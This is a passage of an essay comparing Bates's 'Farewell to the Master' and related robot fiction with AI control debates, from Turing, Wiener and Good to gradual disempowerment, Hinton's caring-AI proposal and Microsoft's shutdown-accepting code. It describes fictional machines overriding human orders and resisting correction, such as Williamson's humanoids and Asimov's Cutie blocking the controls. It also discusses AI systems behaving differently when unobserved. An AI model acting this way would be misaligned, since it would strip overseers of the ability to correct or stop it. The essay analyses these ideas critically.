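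Sledge did get what he wanted, since the humanoids prevent war and sincerely try to make people happy. Their assurance that they cannot injure a human being, except to prevent a greater injury to another, is very close to Asimov's First Law. Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* uses the novelette to illustrate how science fiction writers comment on one another's stories. Asimov's robots are an obvious target of Williamson's story. Asimov and Williamson both let protection override obedience, but Asimov's Machines sideline a few opponents and leave most people with their work, while the humanoids leave people nothing to do.

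In McCaffery's *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991), Williamson said that he wrote the story immediately after the Second World War, in the shadow of the atomic bomb, out of a feeling that inventions made with the best intentions might have disastrous consequences. In his notes, he gave the theme as "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive". He recognised a more personal source only much later. He spent his first three years on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother, afraid of scorpions and mountain lions, kept him too long in a crib that became a "psychological prison". He couldn't hate the people who overprotected him, because he loved them.

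The sequel, *The Humanoids*, which *Astounding* serialised in 1948, appears gentler. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Williamson relented somewhat, and Campbell may have suggested the ending. Williamson confirmed Campbell's part to McCaffery. He had written "With Folded Hands" without consulting Campbell, who bought it and then urged him to look into Joseph Rhine's research on psychic powers at Duke University. Williamson had been planning a tragedy in which the humanoids would acquire these powers themselves and use them to brainwash people. He would tell the ending from the viewpoint of victims who believed they were happy.

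In the published novel, a scientist who has fought the humanoids ends up healthy and grateful to them. Readers can't easily tell whether he has finally understood them or they have altered his mind. Williamson called the ending ambiguous and unsatisfactory, and recalled that no two reviewers, in about fifty newspapers, had read it the same way. His testimony, though given more than thirty years later, is good evidence of Campbell's influence. But the ending is softer only for readers who trust the scientist's contentment, and some of Williamson's original tragedy seems to have survived in it.

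### Gort and irrevocable delegation

Edmund North based his screenplay for *The Day the Earth Stood Still* on an outline he called "Farewell to the Master", according to the Online Archive of California's *North (Edmund H.) Papers, 1934-1968*. Robert Wise's film keeps the landing in Washington, the shooting of Klaatu on arrival, and the robot standing motionless by the ship. But Klaatu survives and goes to live among ordinary people while he looks for a way to deliver a warning. The robot, now called Gort, never speaks, and he takes orders. Klaatu signals to him with a flashlight and teaches a woman named Helen three words to say to the robot in an emergency. When soldiers later kill Klaatu, Gort destroys two guards and advances on Helen. She says the words, and he carries her to the ship, fetches Klaatu's body and revives him.

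Even this power is weaker than Gnut's. According to TCM's *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, the censors objected that only God could bring Klaatu back to life. As a compromise, the filmmakers had Klaatu tell Helen that his revival is temporary and that the power of life and death belongs to a higher spirit.

Klaatu then explains what Gort is. In the speech, which IMDb quotes, he says that the other planets created a race of robot policemen to patrol space and preserve the peace. In matters of aggression, they have given the robots "absolute power over us", and "This power cannot be revoked." This is irrevocable delegation, in which people give machines authority that they cannot take back. Klaatu says that the robots act automatically at the first sign of violence, and that Earth can either live in peace with the other planets or continue on its present course and face destruction.

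The film is closer to Bates's story than it first appears. It loses the shock of his last line, and Gort never claims to be anyone's master, but the audience has watched him take orders from Klaatu and now learns that in one respect he has power over Klaatu. Scifist's *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (2020) goes further and describes the robots as obeying no masters, which is hard to reconcile with the scene in which Helen stops Gort with three words. Perhaps Gort, as a policeman, can take instructions from Klaatu, an ambassador, in a particular case, even though Klaatu cannot abolish the police. The film never translates Helen's words, so they might be a command or only a message.

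Klaatu defends the arrangement by reminding his audience that their ancestors made laws and "hired policemen to enforce them". The comparison is incomplete, because people who hire policemen can also dismiss them and repeal laws that work badly. Klaatu could answer that the threat deters aggressors only because nobody can withdraw it, since a government planning an attack would first switch off the robots if it could. This is a serious argument, and Sledge protected the Prime Directive for much the same reason. But the arrangement lets the robots decide what counts as aggression, and it binds later generations who had no part in the decision. Klaatu says that his people have given up only "the freedom to act irresponsibly", but they can no longer change their minds about what is irresponsible.

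On balance, the film turns the reversal into delegation rather than dropping it. The people on the other planets know that the robots have final authority, and they say they chose this arrangement. With this explanation, North gave the robot the history that Bates had left out.

### The cases beside Bates

| Work | Who made the machine? | How did it gain authority? | Did people agree? | Can they take it back? | Does it mean well? |
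|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Farewell to the Master" | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Apparently, though Bates doesn't state its purposes |
| "Reason" | People | It put preventing harm above orders | Only afterwards | The engineers try and fail | It protects people, perhaps without knowing it |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | People and earlier Machines | It put humanity above individuals | To its economic role, but not to the sidelining of opponents | Probably not | Yes, if Calvin is right |
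| "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" | People | It counted itself as human | No, they don't know | Unresolved | By its own standards |
| "With Folded Hands" | Sledge | It put guarding people above obeying them | Many did, but refusal made no difference | No | Yes |
| *The Day the Earth Stood Still* | The other planets | Its makers gave it authority | The other planets did, but Earth did not | No, according to Klaatu | Unclear, since it acts automatically |

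Most of these machines mean well, and the humanoids are as gentle as Gnut, so his gentleness doesn't show that anyone would welcome the terms of his rule. But the other machines all have known makers and began with a job to do for them, while Bates mentions neither a maker nor an original job for Gnut. Reading him as an early humanoid, or as a Gort who can speak, therefore adds a history of service that isn't in the story.

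## What does the story anticipate in later debates about controlling AI?

The control problem is the question of how people can keep an AI system more capable than themselves acting as they intend, and how to stop it when it does not. When officials in "Farewell to the Master" try to confine Gnut, they face only the second part of this problem, since nobody on Earth ever gave him anything to do.

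The story may resemble later debates about controlling AI, but it does not appear to have influenced them. Samuel Butler did influence those debates, since Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both named him. No AI researcher is known to have mentioned Bates in a comparable way.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, discussed machine dominance twice in 1951. In a lecture called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he assumed for the sake of argument that people could build thinking machines, and he expected these machines to surpass their makers before long. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. Turing's reason was that the machines would be cleverer than people, whereas Butler's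 professor had argued that people could not live without them.

In a radio talk the same year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing said people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", though they would still feel greatly humbled as a species. He did not go on to ask whether a machine that could outthink its operators would anticipate being turned off.

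Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949 he had already written, in a passage that Vice quotes, that any independence people give a machine that learns is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". He developed the idea in a speech in late 1959. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he began with Butler's prediction and admitted that it had not come true, but said that machines' rapid progress had changed matters.

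The published version, Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), compares the machine to a slave. An owner wants a slave to be obedient and intelligent enough to help, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener thought that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master. He also worried that when a machine works out its own methods, its designers no longer understand many of the steps behind its conclusions, so they may not foresee a bad result in time to prevent it.

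A good lawyer can be cleverer than a client about how to reach a goal and still pursue the goal the client chose. But a client who cannot follow the lawyer's reasoning has to trust much of it, and Wiener argues on technical grounds that the operators of learning machines will be in the same position. His Greek slave is the closest of these early examples to Bates's story, because there too an onlooker would have been wrong about which of the two was in charge. But the Roman owned the slave, and nothing in Bates's story shows that Klaatu ever owned Gnut.

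I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the argument that later writers quote most. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines such a machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*).

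Gizmodo points out that writers often leave out this condition, along with the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because people would need the machine's help to control it but could rely on that help only if it was already on their side. They would also have to judge advice from something much cleverer than themselves. Bates's officials face a smaller version of this problem when they wonder whether Gnut will let them encase him. They ask Cliff, who can only guess. Good later became less hopeful, and in an autobiographical note of 1998 he suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should have been "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines from taking over.

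### Judging a machine by what it shows

The museum's assurance that Gnut is harmless assumes that he would move in front of people if he could move at all. Anyone who judges an AI system by its behaviour in tests makes a similar assumption, that the system would act the same way if it had more freedom or believed that nobody was checking. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that several of the properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening.

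Cliff does better than the scientists because his photographs and his nights in the museum give him evidence that nobody had arranged. This seems a sound lesson in how to test something, but Cliff's observation doesn't stay secret. Gnut finds him on the first night and carries on with his work, apparently not caring that he is being watched.

Gnut may stand still simply because he prefers to work when there are no crowds in the way, and the story does not show that he means to deceive anyone. The museum's inference is bad either way. AI developers have one advantage over the museum's scientists, who could not get inside Gnut. They can examine a model's internal workings and run copies of it under many different conditions, although much of what goes on inside remains hard to interpret.

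### Mistaking who holds authority

Cliff and the officials are also wrong about who is in charge. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how whole societies could make the same mistake. They argue that people could lose their influence step by step, as AI takes over the work that institutions now need people to do. This could happen without a revolt or a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

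The argument begins with the claim that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people act deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But these systems also need people to work, pay taxes and staff the police, and that need protects human interests even when nobody is trying to protect them. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Companies mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend.

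Suppose AI then becomes better and cheaper than people at almost everything. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and governments likewise fear falling behind their rivals. As wages shrink, consumers have less say in what the economy produces. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is often true now of governments with large oil revenues. If its police and soldiers are also automated, it no longer has to worry that they will refuse an order. And where a system already rewards something bad for people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.

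The state can regulate companies and voters can restrain the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can also spread the damage. Companies can use their profits to lobby for weaker rules. If the state supports everyone who has lost their wages, it gains power over its citizens just when it stops needing their taxes. Eventually, people may be unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves, and this could happen even if each AI system did what its operators asked throughout.

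For much of this time, people would still seem to be in charge. They would hold elections, and politicians would pass laws, but the politicians would rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, how to write them and what they mean. Such a politician would be rather like Klaatu, if Gnut chose Klaatu as a spokesman.

But Gnut knows that he is the master and can correct Cliff in a sentence. In gradual disempowerment, there may be nobody who could do that, because no single machine needs to hold power or want it. The humans in Bates's story don't lose any influence either, since Gnut leaves and they govern themselves as before. The gradual disempowerment account of how people lose control is much closer to Butler's, and to Dr Gall's explanation in *R.U.R.* of why nobody can stop making robots.

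Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of this kind show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and that the feedback in them only makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that new technologies actually provoke conflict, and that people organise against them or change how they use them. People also act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right, just as depositors who think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of an imminent AI takeover could therefore cause an upheaval before AI is able to take over. Butler's Erewhonians, who fight a civil war over machinery, behave much more as Jedlička expects.

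Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and act together. They argue that economic pressure would weaken political resistance, and that automated security forces could stop protests before they had any effect. This argument is convincing for the late stages but less so for the early ones, when a strike can still close a business and an election can still remove a government. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people would organise while they still had that power.

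Bates's ending has some bearing on later debates about controlling AI, because people can't oppose a machine's authority if they don't know it exists. Nobody in the story protests against Gnut's authority or welcomes it, since Cliff never tells them about it.

### Would a kindly master be acceptable?

Gnut is tender with Klaatu and spares the people who attack him, so a reader may wonder what would be wrong with such a master. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has come close to recommending one. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that attempts to keep AI submissive would fail, because systems much more intelligent than people would get round any restriction. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He wanted developers to give AI something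 like a maternal instinct, so that it would still care about people once it became more powerful than them. CNN reported that he did not know how to do this technically.

In November 2026, Hinton told a Toronto audience that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). If he is right, an alternative to control is more urgent than it was in 2025, but there is less time to develop one.

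Hinton's proposal is attractive because it doesn't require people to outwit the machine. A mother who loves her child does not want to stop loving it, and a system that truly cared about people would likewise have a reason to keep caring. But if developers got the caring slightly wrong, the system would have the same reason to protect the flawed version, which would make the mistake hard to correct. Williamson's humanoids are devoted in just this way, and nobody can correct them. Most children also grow up and leave home, whereas people might never catch up with an AI that looked after them. If it looked after them badly, no relatives or courts would have the power to intervene.

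Microsoft has proposed almost the opposite. In September 2026 its AI division published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) for comment. The code ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Models must accept being shut down, and they must fail at a task rather than get round the rules. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the division, described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. It is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026).

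Microsoft's guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI", and it cited recent hacking campaigns carried out with AI agents as one reason for acting now, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026). In its code, Microsoft expects superintelligent systems to surpass people at most tasks within a decade and calls containing, controlling and aligning them "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced", according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026).

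The best argument for Microsoft's approach is that nobody has to get a model's values right on the first attempt. If a system turns out to have the wrong goals, people can stop it and try again. Hinton and Wiener would both doubt, however, that a system far more intelligent than its operators would keep obeying them. People can also use their control to do harm, as the governments in *R.U.R.* do when they order obedient robots to massacre civilians. And obedient models could still replace people in one job after another, so the code alone would not prevent gradual disempowerment.

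Both proposals would require developers to train a model, either to accept shutdown or to care, and then to find out whether the training had worked. A model that accepts shutdown during testing might accept it every time, or only while it has nothing to gain by refusing.

Developers could try to build a model that both cares about people and accepts shutdown. These aims conflict when the model believes that shutting it down would hurt people. A mother wouldn't let a small child send her away in an emergency, and Asimov's Cutie keeps the engineers from the controls for a similar reason. Microsoft's model would have to let people shut it down. As long as people can still switch systems off, Microsoft's answer seems better, because people who make a wrong decision can usually reverse it. Hinton's proposal becomes more attractive the more certain one is that control will fail anyway.

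Gnut would not satisfy either of them, because he will not stay confined and whatever parental love he shows is for Klaatu. A mother's love for her own child does not protect other people's children. Gnut does humans little harm because he chooses to spare them, and Bates gives them no way to ensure that he always will.

### Where the parallel fails

The largest difference between the story and the control problem is that Gnut comes from somewhere else. Humans did not design him, so they can't choose his aims, test him before releasing him or decide not to build him. They can only respond to a being who is already stronger than they are. Their position is closer to that of a country that has just met a much more powerful foreign state and killed its ambassador.

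AI developers have all the choices that the people in the story lack, and most work on the control problem is about how to make those choices. Wiener wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. Bates doesn't say whether anyone put a purpose into Gnut, so the story cannot show how a machine comes to have good or bad aims, or what its makers should have done differently.

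Like the humans who face Gnut, modern developers can be unsure of a machine's aims, because they shape a model's aims through training rather than writing them in line by line. But developers can change the training and try again, or leave a model unreleased. Williamson's Sledge and the planets that created the robot police in the 1951 film had similar choices, so those stories are better comparisons on this point.

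### Fiction as evidence

Even a closer parallel would face an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complained that when he raised advanced AI, people immediately brought up the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He argued that an author chooses what happens in a story, so the events are not evidence of what would happen in reality. A forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes, but a storyteller has to pick one and fill in the details. Those details can make readers overlook other possibilities, even when they know the story is invented.

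Much of what happens in "Farewell to the Master" serves the plot, so it tells us little about real machines. Gnut melts his way out of the glasstex because Bates needed him at the tomb that night, and his escape doesn't show how often real attempts at confinement fail. Nor is his kindness evidence that powerful machines will be kind.

Forty-two years before Yudkowsky, Good had written that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". He had just said that the ultraintelligent machine must be docile, and he found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. The two positions are compatible, because Good credited science fiction with noticing a condition that other people had overlooked and then supported that condition with his own argument. Readers can treat the museum's mistake in the same way. A machine's stillness doesn't prove that it can't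 move, and this would be true even if Gnut never moved in Bates's story.
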